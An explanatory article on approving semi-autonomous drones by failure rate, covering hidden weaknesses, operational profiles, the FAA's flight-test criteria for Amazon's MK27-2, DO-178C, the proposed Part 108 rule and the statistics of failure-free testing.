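# Approving semi-autonomous drones and robots by failure rate: hidden weaknesses and pre-market review

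## What a failure-rate approval is and how a weakness survives it

A failure-rate approval is a regulator's permission to sell or operate a machine, granted because the machine fails rarely enough. The failure rate is the number of failures of a defined kind per hour, flight or mile. Aviation regulators have judged airliner systems this way since the 1960s. The same reasoning now extends to semi-autonomous machines, meaning drones and other robots that can sense, decide and act without continuous human control while a person supervises and can intervene.

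A delivery drone can meet the required failure rate and still have a hidden weakness, which is a condition in which it is likely to fail dangerously and which the approval tests rarely or never produced. Suppose the manufacturer has flown the drone for many hours over open ground, and the regulator has accepted the test record, so an operator may lawfully fly it over a city. Suppose also that the drone tends to fly into a wall when it loses its navigation signal between two towers, and nobody has examined what it does there. The test record may be accurate and the approval lawful, but the people under the flight path still bear a risk that nobody has estimated.

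Such conditions are ordinary in cities. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, robotics researchers at Queensland University of Technology, cite changing winds around buildings, interruptions to navigation signals, and large numbers of aircraft in the same area (Aerospace Testing International, 2026). They wrote after almost 90 drones from a swarm of about a thousand fell into Sydney's Darling Harbour during a light show, an accident that observers blamed on radio interference. Show drones differ from delivery drones, and it is unclear whether anyone had tested the swarm against interference. But if interference was to blame, this was a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several machines, sensors or safeguards together.

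### The parts of a failure-rate criterion

A failure-rate criterion has four parts: a definition of failure, a unit of exposure, a threshold, and the evidence that the regulator will accept.

A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of airliners, a component fails when it no longer functions as intended. Errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, may cause failures but do not themselves count as failures. If a drone hits an overhead cable because it uses a landing routine whose developers never thought of cables, the routine has arguably not stopped functioning as intended, since nobody intended it to handle them. The FAA covers such cases with a wider term, "failure condition", which includes the harmful results of errors as well as failures.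 A criterion that counted only broken parts would miss these cases, and there are probably many of them. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements, and none from programming errors.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) matches the unit of failure to the kind of system. A rate per hour suits a system that continuously controls a dangerous process. The probability of failure on demand makes more sense for an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. Flight controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may describe them better than a rate per hour. Suppose a drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance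 of crashing at each landing and never fails otherwise. In 20,000 hours of flying, it will crash six times on average if each flight lasts 20 minutes, but only once if each lasts two hours. Longer test flights would therefore make the same drone look six times better. To guard against this, the FAA says that when a failure is specific to one phase of flight, airliner manufacturers should meet the limit in that phase and not average the risk over the whole flight.

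The threshold in civil aviation depends on the severity of the consequences. The FAA uses five classes for airliner systems.

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
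| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion comes from the standards that the British Civil Aviation Authority set for the Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which left a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. It then assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically through its systems and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each one per billion hours. The FAA recounts this history and adds that the numbers apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards. A calculated rate below one in a billion is not enough if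 experience indicates that the failure can occur, and, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to apply the same rate to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. For low-risk drones, the FAA instead uses durability and reliability (D&R) testing, in which the applicant flies the drone for a set time without failure, as in the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for Amazon's MK27-2 delivery drone.

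Airliner software is approved on evidence about how it was developed, and nobody measures its failure rate to compare it with the threshold. FAA's *AC 20-115D*, the guidance on airborne software, refers manufacturers to industry documents that set objectives for the development process, activities that meet them, and evidence that the manufacturer has met them. Rushby calls this a conundrum because the thresholds are failure rates, while the software evidence concerns correctness. More dangerous software has to meet more objectives. Under the guideline in force when he wrote, there were 66 at the highest level and 28 at the lowest level that had any.

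He solves this by treating the chance that software fails as at most the chance that it is imperfect multiplied by the chance that it fails if it is imperfect. Nuclear regulators assume the software is imperfect and ask for extensive random testing, typically to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. Aircraft regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on careful development. Other regulators ask for a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. How much test flights prove depends partly on statistical confidence.

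### Random failures and systematic faults

Bearings wear out at different speeds, but engineers can run a few hundred, record when each one fails, and predict the failure rate of the next thousand. Backups work well against random hardware failures like these because a second motor will rarely fail in the same minute as the first.

A systematic fault is a flaw in design or software that causes failure every time its trigger occurs. Every copy of the drone has it from the first day. A backup computer that runs the same program on the same input will produce the same error, which is why the FAA includes errors in requirements, design and implementation among its potential sources of common-cause failure. A runtime monitor is a separate function that watches the system in use and triggers a safe action when a limit is crossed. It is more likely to help than a backup computer, as long as it does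 not share the flaw.

A failure rate for software seems meaningful even though software does not wear out, because the environment in which it runs can change. Jones (2020) makes this point about the environment in *What do we know about software reliability?*, in reply to engineers who infer that such a rate is close to meaningless. A program responds in the same way whenever exactly the same circumstances recur, but nobody knows when they will recur, so its failure rate is the rate at which the circumstances that make it fail occur. Littlewood and Strigini therefore hold that software reliability always means reliability in a particular environment. In 1993, they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict from this how reliable it would be in another.

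Triggers can be very rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. No test programme lasts that long, but a fleet of 1,000 machines in continuous use accumulates 5,000 years of running in five years. Each such fault would, on average, cause one error in that time, even if service were no harsher than testing.

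A large fault can also stay hidden. Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, studied defects that occupy a connected region of a program's possible inputs. The inputs to a real-time system such as a flight controller change gradually, so they follow a path through the possible inputs instead of being sampled at random. How long the system runs before failing then depends more on the path, how fast the inputs change, and the defect's surface area than on the defect's volume. A drone that always flies the same test routes may therefore pass close to a large defect for a long time without entering it.

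Many drones also contain learned components, which are software trained on data instead of programmed with written rules, for instance to recognise people below. A weakness in such a component may be a range of scenes in which it tends to be wrong, rather than a faulty line of code. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), statistical studies of whole robots, including self-driving cars and weeding robots, usually leave out what is known about the robots' learned components.

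### How the rate depends on where the drone flies

The dependence on environment has a simple mathematical form. Divide all flights into conditions that do not overlap and that together cover every case. Let *p* be the share of flights that meet a given condition, and *f* the chance that the drone fails on such a flight. Then, for *n* conditions,

failure rate per flight = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*f*ₙ

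The *f* values describe the drone and the *p* values describe its surroundings. Software engineers call the set of *p* values an operational profile. A drone has at least two such profiles. The test profile is how often each condition occurs in testing, and the deployment profile is how often it occurs in service. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) combines failure probabilities with a usage profile in the same way for ordinary software, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does so for groups of AI language models.

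Suppose that a drone fails on half of its flights with low sun on wet ground and never fails otherwise. A systematic fault causes failure every time its exact trigger occurs, but only half of these flights contain that trigger. The drone is tested around midday at a dry site, but in service it flies at all hours in a rainy city.

| | Testing | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flights that meet C | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
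| Chance of failure in C | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Failure rate per flight | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The failure rate rises 200-fold although the drone has not changed. If the regulator's limit were one failure in 10,000 flights, the drone would pass with a failure rate of half the limit, then fail at 100 times the limit. An operator with 1,000 flights a day would expect ten failures a day, instead of the one every 20 days expected from the test rate. The testers would probably have had no warning, because in 1,000 test flights there is about a 90% chance that no flight meets C.

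In the extreme case, a condition never occurs in testing, so its *p* there is zero and its term drops out of the sum whatever its *f*. The measured rate is then the same whether the drone handles that condition perfectly or crashes in it every time. The weights can also shift the other way. A manufacturer who tests mostly in bad weather will get a rate that is too pessimistic for a mild climate.

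Published results for learned software show the same effect. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. By the formula, a user who drew 90% of their questions from the easier set would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%. Ordinary accuracy testing does not reveal this difference because, as *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) notes, it assumes that the test set represents actual use.

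Airliner guidance contains a partial remedy. When manufacturers have designed an airplane for a discrete condition, such as landing in very poor visibility, the FAA says they should usually set the probability of encountering it to 1. A reviewer who did this in the example would judge the drone by its failure rate within C, which is one in two. However, the same guidance lets manufacturers use accepted probabilities for a range of weather and operating conditions. More importantly, the remedy works only if somebody thinks of the condition first, and the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states they might enter.

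### What the developer knows and what the regulator approves

The values of *p* and *f* in the formula are the same whether the developer has never examined the drone's performance in C or has seen it fail there and kept quiet. A regulator who receives only the overall rate therefore cannot tell whether to search for an unexamined weakness or to address the disclosure and liability questions raised by a known, unreported one.

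Approvals also differ in what they cover. Approval of a design covers a model of drone. The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) sets out the criteria for one such model, the Hummingbird, from the delivery company Wing. Approval of an operation covers who flies the drone, where, and for what task. The FAA's proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, would keep the two separate. Operators would need a permit for lower-risk flights or a certificate for higher-risk ones, and the aircraft would need a separate "airworthiness acceptance", according to the law firm Crowell's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. To obtain this acceptance, manufacturers would show that they comply with FAA-approved industry standards instead of going through traditional certification, according to Flying's *Breaking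 Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* reports that the draft went to the White House for review in July 2026, and Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that it was still under federal review on 3 December.

In the formula, design approval mainly concerns *f* and operational approval mainly concerns *p*. The approved operating conditions, which regulators call a "concept of operations" or an "operational design domain", are the places, weather, tasks and traffic for which the regulator has approved the system. They determine which terms may enter the sum but not how those terms are weighted, so for autonomous vehicles *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* calls for probabilities within the operational design domain, not just a list of possible scenarios. The drone in the example could properly hold both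 approvals. Whoever reviewed the design saw a rate of 0.00005, and whoever approved the route saw that low sun and wet ground were within the permitted weather. Unless one of them also asks how often C occurs on that route, nobody calculates the rate of one failure in 100 flights.

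## How the FAA tests delivery drones by flying them without failure

In October 2017 Amazon applied to the FAA for a type certificate, or design approval, for the delivery drone now called the MK27-2. The FAA treated the drone as a special class of aircraft and wrote criteria for this one model. It published the final criteria in the Federal Register in January 2022. In the same document it replied to 27 commenters, explaining why it accepted or rejected their requests about what to examine. The criteria do not cover the MK30, a later Amazon model.

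The MK27-2 weighs up to 89 pounds (40 kg) and is about two metres wide. Amazon proposed to fly it over people and out of the pilot's sight, at up to 400 feet and 60 knots, with one pilot supervising as many as 20 aircraft. The FAA calls this design low-risk, which is fair compared with an airliner, but at full speed the drone would hit something with about as much energy as if it had fallen nearly 50 metres.

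The type certificate covers only the aircraft, not the control station or the radio link. The FAA sets minimum specifications for those as an operating limitation. Test flights must use equipment that meets but does not exceed these specifications, so a manufacturer cannot pass with a better radio than its operators will have.

### From the operating concept to the test programme

The applicant first writes a concept of operations (section D&R.001 of the criteria), which describes the type of flying, weather, communications, geographic boundaries and how congested the area is. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union in North America, asked that this description be detailed enough to determine the extent of testing and the limits on use, and the FAA agreed.

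The number of test hours depends on this document. The FAA first proposed tying the testing to the highest population density under the flight path, but dropped the idea because density can misstate how many people are below the drone. A drone may cross a crowded city along a greenway where few people walk, or fly over an industrial district where few people live but many work during the day. Under the final criteria, a drone that sprays crops in the countryside needs fewer hours than the same aircraft delivering parcels in a city.

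The criteria don't specify how many hours either would need. The applicant proposes a means of compliance, and the FAA accepts it in correspondence about the individual project. One commenter asked whether the tests were meant to show that the drone met a quantitative safety objective, and the FAA did not name one in its reply. Another wanted assurance that the agency would treat all applicants equally, which outsiders cannot check without the numbers. The published criteria define failure and the kind of evidence required, but they don't include a threshold.

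The FAA requires more test hours for drones that will fly in cities because more people could be hurt there. Those extra hours expose the drone to urban conditions only if the applicant plans the flights to include them.

### Flying the hours

The central requirement, D&R.300, is that the drone complete its test flights with no failure that leads to loss of flight, loss of control, loss of containment (leaving the permitted area), or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. When a commenter asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, the FAA replied that no percentage would be.

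The method's broad definitions are a strength. Loss of flight means the drone cannot complete its flight as planned, which includes flying into the ground or an obstacle while under full control. A drone that hit an overhead cable would fail the test even if no part of it had malfunctioned.

Several further conditions make the flights harder to arrange in the manufacturer's favour:

- Once an aircraft has begun its compliance tests, all its flights must go into the test report.
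- The tests must not require exceptional piloting skill or alertness.
- The test aircraft must undergo the same worst-case handling and transport as aircraft in service, and may receive no extra maintenance.
- Flights must include the environmental conditions expected in service, including electromagnetic interference.

However, the reporting condition applies to each aircraft only from the start of its compliance testing, so it does not cover crashes during earlier development flights.

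Two other conditions affect how much the test profile differs from the deployment profile. The applicant must fly a distribution of routes representative of the planned operations, which brings the two profiles closer together and makes the test record more relevant to service. It must also fly the most adverse combinations of 13 listed factors. This gives difficult conditions more weight than they would have in ordinary service, so testers are more likely to find a weakness that appears in rare conditions.

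It is hard to know which combinations are the most adverse. Even if each of the 13 factors had only two settings, there would be 8,192 combinations, so somebody must choose which to test. Most of the factors are things that strain an airframe, a battery or a pilot: distance, duration, weight, centre of gravity, air density, temperature, airspeed, wind, battery capacity and the number of aircraft per pilot. An engineer can work out in advance that a heavy drone in hot, thin air and a strong wind is close to its limits. The worst scene for software that interprets camera images is much less obvious. Night flying, weather and route complexity are on the list, but sun angle and surface reflections are not. The drone from the earlier example, which fails in low sun over wet ground, would encounter those conditions in testing only by chance or because somebody had thought to include them. The applicant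 could add more factors, since the 13 are a minimum.

The Small UAV Coalition, a trade group, objected that the rule was too strict. It pointed out that a drone might monitor its own condition and land early in a safe place to avoid losing control, and argued that such a landing should not invalidate the test. The FAA replied that any unplanned landing outside a designated area is a failure. This keeps the count simple, but it gives manufacturers some reason to make their drones less likely to land as a precaution during the test period.

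The coalition also asked that one failure not automatically restart the count of test flights if the applicant found the root cause and validated a fix. There is a case for restarting, since a fix changes the drone and the earlier hours were flown by a slightly different machine. But investigating why a drone failed may reveal more about a systematic fault than several hundred more hours of flight in which nothing triggers the fault. The FAA replied that the purpose was to accumulate successful flight hours and that it did not intend to require analysis as part of the process.

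### Making components fail

Failure-free flying reveals little about how a drone behaves when something breaks, because nothing important breaks in a successful test. D&R.305 separately requires the applicant to cause probable failures and show that the drone stays under control and within its permitted area. At a minimum, the tests cover the propulsion system, the command link to the pilot, GPS, the control station, and any flight control component with no backup. Each test takes place at the most critical phase of flight, with the pilot supervising the maximum number of aircraft.

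Parts whose failure would inevitably bring the drone down are exempt. The FAA compares them to the main spar of an airplane's wing, which cannot fail safely, so it is sensible to inspect and replace it on schedule. The drone's manufacturer must list such parts and set mandatory maintenance or life limits for them.

This works well for parts that wear out, but less well for hazards that arise while every part is working. One commenter asked the FAA to add vortex ring state, in which a rotorcraft descends into its own downwash and loses lift. The FAA declined because vortex ring state is an aerodynamic condition that the drone may encounter during flight testing, and "not a component subject to failure". By the same reasoning, a vision system that mistakes a wet road for open sky would not belong in these tests unless its camera had failed. Such errors are left to the D&R.300 flights, where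 they may not occur.

The list includes loss of navigation, but ALPA asked for tests of specific cases, including simultaneous disruption of the command link and the navigation signal. It also warned that loss of satellite navigation could disable the functions that depend on it, such as the virtual fence that keeps a drone inside its area, which would be a common-cause failure. The FAA answered that its existing criteria covered the problem, since the drone must carry out a safe, predetermined action whenever it loses its command link, and must stay controlled and contained if it loses GPS. But the list names the two losses separately and does not mention both happening at once.

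The FAA also considered degraded navigation less worrying than a degraded command link. Its example was a drone that has poor GPS reception on the ground and regains good reception above the trees. But when a delivery drone descends between buildings, its reception gets worse as it approaches people and walls.

D&R.305 requires control and containment but not completion of the flight, which is sensible because a drone without GPS ought to land. However, the criteria class a controlled flight into an obstacle as a loss of flight, not a loss of control. Under a literal reading, a drone that lost GPS and flew steadily into a wall inside its permitted area would therefore pass this test. The FAA would probably not accept that result, and the same collision would count as a failure in the D&R.300 flights. D&R.305 also does not require the applicant to run the GPS test near obstacles.

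The last group of tests, D&R.310, covers functions. The applicant must show, among other things, that the pilot can regain the command link after losing it, re-route the drone in flight, end the flight safely, and abort a take-off or landing. Honeywell, which makes aircraft systems, asked the FAA to let an automated system, rather than the pilot, re-route the drone and end the flight. The FAA refused because the pilot is directly responsible for the flight.

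Applicants have to demonstrate other functions only if they request approval for them. These include virtual fencing and the ability to detect and avoid other aircraft and obstacles. ALPA wanted both to be compulsory. The FAA replied that there were other ways to keep a flight contained or prevent a collision, and that it did not want to prescribe a design.

### The analysis that the FAA declined to require

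D&R.110 requires the applicant to verify by testing all software that could affect safe operation, control every change to it, and record its defects. To leave a program out of the testing, the applicant must provide an assessment showing that it has no effect on safety.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggested requiring the applicant either to establish system requirements and implement them correctly, or to follow a structured development process for critical software. The FAA said that directly evaluating the development process was more detailed than it intended, since D&R testing evaluates the whole system and not its individual components. ALPA asked that all equipment meet the standard for airliner systems, which includes a safety analysis of how each system could fail and how severe the result would be. The FAA considered this inappropriate for a smaller and less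 complex aircraft and found that "system reliability through testing will ensure the safety of this design".

The FAA had reasonable grounds for this approach. The drones carry no people and are far smaller than airliners. Testing the complete drone runs the software with the real sensors, motors, radio and pilot, so it can catch faulty interactions that a review of separate components would miss. It also leaves manufacturers free to choose their engineering methods. The type certificate alone does not permit deliveries, because an operator needs further approvals, in which the FAA can add restrictions.

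The claim about complexity is the weakest part. The MK27-2 is mechanically simpler than an airliner, but its software must do much of what an airliner's crew does while its pilot supervises up to 19 other aircraft. Whole-aircraft testing also exercises only the software states that the flights happen to produce, and no choice of flights entirely removes this limitation. Safety analysis starts from the harmful outcome and works back to its possible causes, so it can identify a dangerous state that no flight has reached. It can miss things too, but for different reasons.

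The FAA's reply about emergency equipment is harder to defend. EASA asked whether applicants would have to demonstrate functions that a successful flight does not use, such as deploying an emergency recovery system. The FAA said no. Equipment that normal operation does not need requires no evaluation of its specific function, and the test flights only have to show that carrying it does not interfere with normal flight. If a parachute opens during D&R.300 testing and the drone comes down outside the recovery zone, the applicant has failed. In a successful test programme, the parachute has therefore probably never opened, and the FAA approves the drone with little or no evidence that it would. A manufacturer may well test its parachute anyway, but these criteria do not require it to.

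### What the airliner software standard would have added

Two individual commenters asked the FAA to require that critical drone software meet DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software. The FAA replied that it might accept DO-178C as one of several options, but that requiring it would conflict with its policy of specifying results instead of methods.

DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst outcome a malfunction could cause. The level determines which objectives the developer must meet in planning, writing requirements, coding, reviewing and testing.

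| Level | Worst outcome | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision must be shown to change the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision must go every possible way |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement must run at least once |
| D | Minor | 26 | No such requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No such requirement |

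The last column describes a check that has no equivalent in flight testing. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. As an invented example, suppose the MK27-2 had a branch of code to handle GPS returning halfway through an emergency descent. If GPS never returned at that moment in any test flight, the branch would never run, and nobody could tell that from a clean flight record. At level C or above, the developer would find that the branch had not run and would have to add a test, correct the requirements, remove the code, or justify keeping it.

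But the check works only on code that exists. If nobody wrote a requirement or any code for overhead cables, the tests can exercise every line and the drone will still hit a cable. This is a serious limitation, since Rushby traced essentially all failures of flight software to wrong requirements. It suggests that ALPA's request for a safety analysis and EASA's for system requirements would have done more against hidden weaknesses than DO-178C's coverage rules alone. Coverage is also of little use for learned components, because a single image may run nearly every line of a neural network's code without revealing what the network will do with the next image.

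D&R testing shows how the drone behaved in the conditions flown but provides little evidence about how developers built the software. DO-178C provides that evidence, along with evidence about how they checked it. It assigns software no failure rate, even at level A, so it is not simply a stricter version of D&R testing. A regulator could ask for both, but the FAA required only D&R testing for the MK27-2.

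### Flying under an exemption

An American operator can also fly a drone whose design has no type certificate. Federal law allows the government to decide that a particular drone may fly safely without an airworthiness certificate, after considering its size, weight, speed, capabilities and closeness to people and airports. The operator petitions for an exemption from the rules it cannot meet and must show that the exemption would not reduce safety or that the operation would provide an equivalent level of safety. The FAA may grant the petition with conditions, such as limits on where the drone may fly. Small drones flown under the ordinary commercial rules in Part 107 need a waiver instead, but those rules did not apply to the MK27-2 because it exceeds their 55-pound limit.

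A company that delivers parcels also needs operating approval. The FAA told commenters on the MK27-2 that operators would need an air carrier certificate, whatever the status of the design, and that it would impose any further limits during operating approval. It gave similar answers about several other matters, including anti-collision lights and control station security.

The exemption route is flexible, since the FAA can assess one drone on one set of routes and restrict it accordingly. In principle, this gives the agency a better opportunity than type certification does to ask how often a dangerous condition will occur in a particular place. But an exemption need not rest on a D&R programme, and the evidence behind one approval may differ from the evidence behind the next. The route is also slow. Crowell describes an industry that felt held back by needing individual permission for flights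 beyond the operator's sight. In its 2023 request for comment, *UAS Beyond Visual Line-of-Sight Operations*, the FAA sought technical advice on how it might handle future exemptions while it considered a general rule.

### The proposed Part 108

That general rule is Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025 and which would replace much of this case-by-case work. According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), package delivery and other operations now flown under exemptions would be expected to move to the new rule as those exemptions expire.

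The main change to how drone designs are approved is that the manufacturer itself would declare that its drone complies with industry standards accepted by the FAA. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that these standards would cover design, production and testing. They would therefore largely determine whether a drone has to fly a set number of hours without failure, or whether its developers have to follow something like DO-178C. The FAA's power to accept or reject a standard would become more important than its judgement of any single drone.

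The FAA had to approve the operating limitations in the MK27-2's flight manual. Under the proposal, manufacturers would decide how fast, how far and in what weather their drones may fly, and operators would have to stay within those limits, according to Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*. Manufacturers know their drones best, but they have a commercial reason to set wide limits, and they cannot exclude a condition that they have not recognised as dangerous. The government would still control some matters through five categories of population density and a ban on flights over large open-air gatherings.

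AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the main trade association for uncrewed vehicles, defends self-declaration by comparing it with the system for light sport aircraft, where manufacturers already declare compliance with industry standards. It adds that the FAA would remain the primary safety backstop. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) rescinded, with immediate effect, a declaration it had accepted 13 months earlier for flights over people by the Skydio X10, a small drone fitted with a parachute. Withdrawal can stop further flights, but it comes after the FAA has allowed the drone to fly over people.

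Part 108 would provide some evidence from drones already in service. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that manufacturers would keep compliance and software records, while operators would have to report every loss of control, any damage above $500, and failures of automated services. These reports could reveal a weakness that the tests missed if it led to one of the listed events, but operators might not have to report a near miss with a wall.

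Software would also be responsible for more of the flight. Flight coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of steering the drone by hand. Operators have warned that this effectively rules out traditional piloting (DLA Piper, 2025). If so, a skilled person will less often be able to rescue a drone from a situation its developers did not foresee, so the content of the software standards will matter more.

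The FAA's 2025 proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, drew more than a million comments. One of the main disputes is over right of way. In some circumstances, drones would have priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants drones to be able to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. ALPA had sought a similar requirement for the MK27-2, without success.

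Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, but the agency missed the deadline. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that on the morning of 8 December the rule was still in the White House review that began on 10 July. Until a final rule takes effect, operators who want to fly beyond the pilot's sight must still seek individual waivers or exemptions.

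## How much a failure-free test record proves

Under the FAA's criteria, a drone passes its main test only if it completes all its flight hours without a failure. Its true failure rate may still be well above zero, because an unreliable drone can get through a short test by luck. How high that rate could plausibly be depends mainly on the number of hours flown.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drone fails at an average rate of *λ* per hour, and that what happens in one hour does not affect any other. Then

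probability of flying *T* hours without failure = *e*^(−*λT*)

where *e* is about 2.718. A longer test or a higher failure rate makes a clean test less likely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians usually set this probability to 5% and solve for *λ*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *λT* = 3 and *λ* = 3/*T*. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *T* hours without failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*T*.

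After 360 hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 120 hours. If each delivery flight lasts 20 minutes, that is one failure in 360 flights, so an operator with 1,000 flights a day could have nearly three failures a day. The drone may be far more reliable than this, but the test doesn't rule out that many failures. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million hours would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or more than three years for a fleet of 100 drones flying day and night.

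The 95% confidence level is a convention. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At 50% confidence, 360 failure-free hours would support a limit of one failure in about 520 hours, compared with one in 78 hours at 99%.

The 95% means that a drone no better than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. A drone that passes can still have much less than a 95% chance of being better than the limit. Suppose manufacturers submit 100 designs, of which 95 fail once in 120 hours and five almost never fail. About five of the bad designs will pass by luck along with the five good ones, so roughly half of the approved drones will be bad. How much a clean test proves therefore depends partly on how likely the drones were to be good before testing.

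### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three requires a constant failure rate, independent hours, unchanged software, and a test profile that matches the deployment profile.

Ten drones that each fly 36 hours produce a 360-hour record, but that record provides no information about a connector that works loose after 100 hours. The limit of one failure in 120 hours therefore applies only to nearly new drones. A failure rate that changes during a flight causes a similar problem. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, that testers would then have to estimate the rate separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing.

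Hours are not independent if failures come in clusters. Suppose a test team flies 12 hours a day for 30 days, or 360 hours in total. On average, one day in 30 has gusts that the drone handles badly, and 12 hours of flying on such a day produces an average of three failures. The drone never fails on other days. Its long-run rate is one failure in 120 hours, so the rule of three implies a 5% chance of a clean test. The actual chance is about 38%, mostly because the test samples only 30 days of weather and may not include a day with such gusts.

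Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined an extreme version of this problem by comparing a model with independent outcomes to one in which each outcome may depend on the one before. Under the second model, if an assessor has any doubt about independence, the confidence they can guarantee rises at first as failure-free results accumulate, then eventually falls toward zero. It falls because persistent conditions can produce very long failure-free runs even in unreliable software.

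Test hours logged before a software update come from a different version of the program. The update may be harmless, but the earlier test record isn't enough to establish that. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant updates or changes of environment.

Finally, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for the mix of conditions in the test. In the earlier example of low sun on wet ground, the failure rate rose 200-fold in service because the mix changed. An assessor can judge this risk better by applying the same reasoning to one condition at a time. A 360-hour test contains 1,080 flights of 20 minutes. If five of them take place in low sun on wet ground and all five succeed, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure in that condition is 45% per flight. Another thousand failure-free flights at midday would roughly halve the overall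 limit but leave the limit for low sun on wet ground at 45%.

### Passing on a later attempt

The 5% chance of passing a bad drone applies to a single attempt. A drone that fails on average once in 360 hours passes a 360-hour test with probability *e*^(−1), or 37%. If the manufacturer can restart the test after each failure without improving the drone, the drone passes at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.63³, or 75%, and at least once in five attempts with probability 90%.

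A worse drone, which fails once in 120 hours, has a 14% chance of passing within three attempts. The regulator would have to lengthen each attempt to about 490 hours to bring that chance back down to 5%.

Another option is to count the failed attempts. Suppose the first attempt failed after 60 hours, the second failed after 100 hours, and the third lasted the full 360 hours. The record is then two failures in 520 hours, and the 95% limit is about one failure in 83 hours instead of one in 120. The FAA can do this calculation for official attempts but not for rehearsals during development, which manufacturers don't have to report.

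Manufacturers usually change the drone between attempts, which gives them a reason to discard the earlier hours. That reason is most convincing if they have found the cause of the failure, can reproduce it, and can show that the fix prevents it without breaking anything else. But discarding the hours also discards the failure, which is evidence about how many other faults the drone is likely to have. Suppose that the rate of one failure in 360 hours comes from ten faults, each equally likely to cause a failure, and that the manufacturer perfectly repairs each fault that ends an attempt. The drone then has a 79% chance of passing within three attempts, and when it passes it still has at least 80% of its original failure rate.

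Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards. Starting a new test record after a repair is therefore reasonable if the repaired fault caused most of the failures and the new version flies enough hours to justify approval without counting the earlier hours.

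Repeated testing and repair also bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system whose developers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost 12-fold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than four-fold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing each one improves reliability less.

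### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

They then looked at whether engineers could avoid such long tests. One idea is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If this trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Faster testing could help with a system that receives one input a month, but flight controls already process ten or more a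 second.

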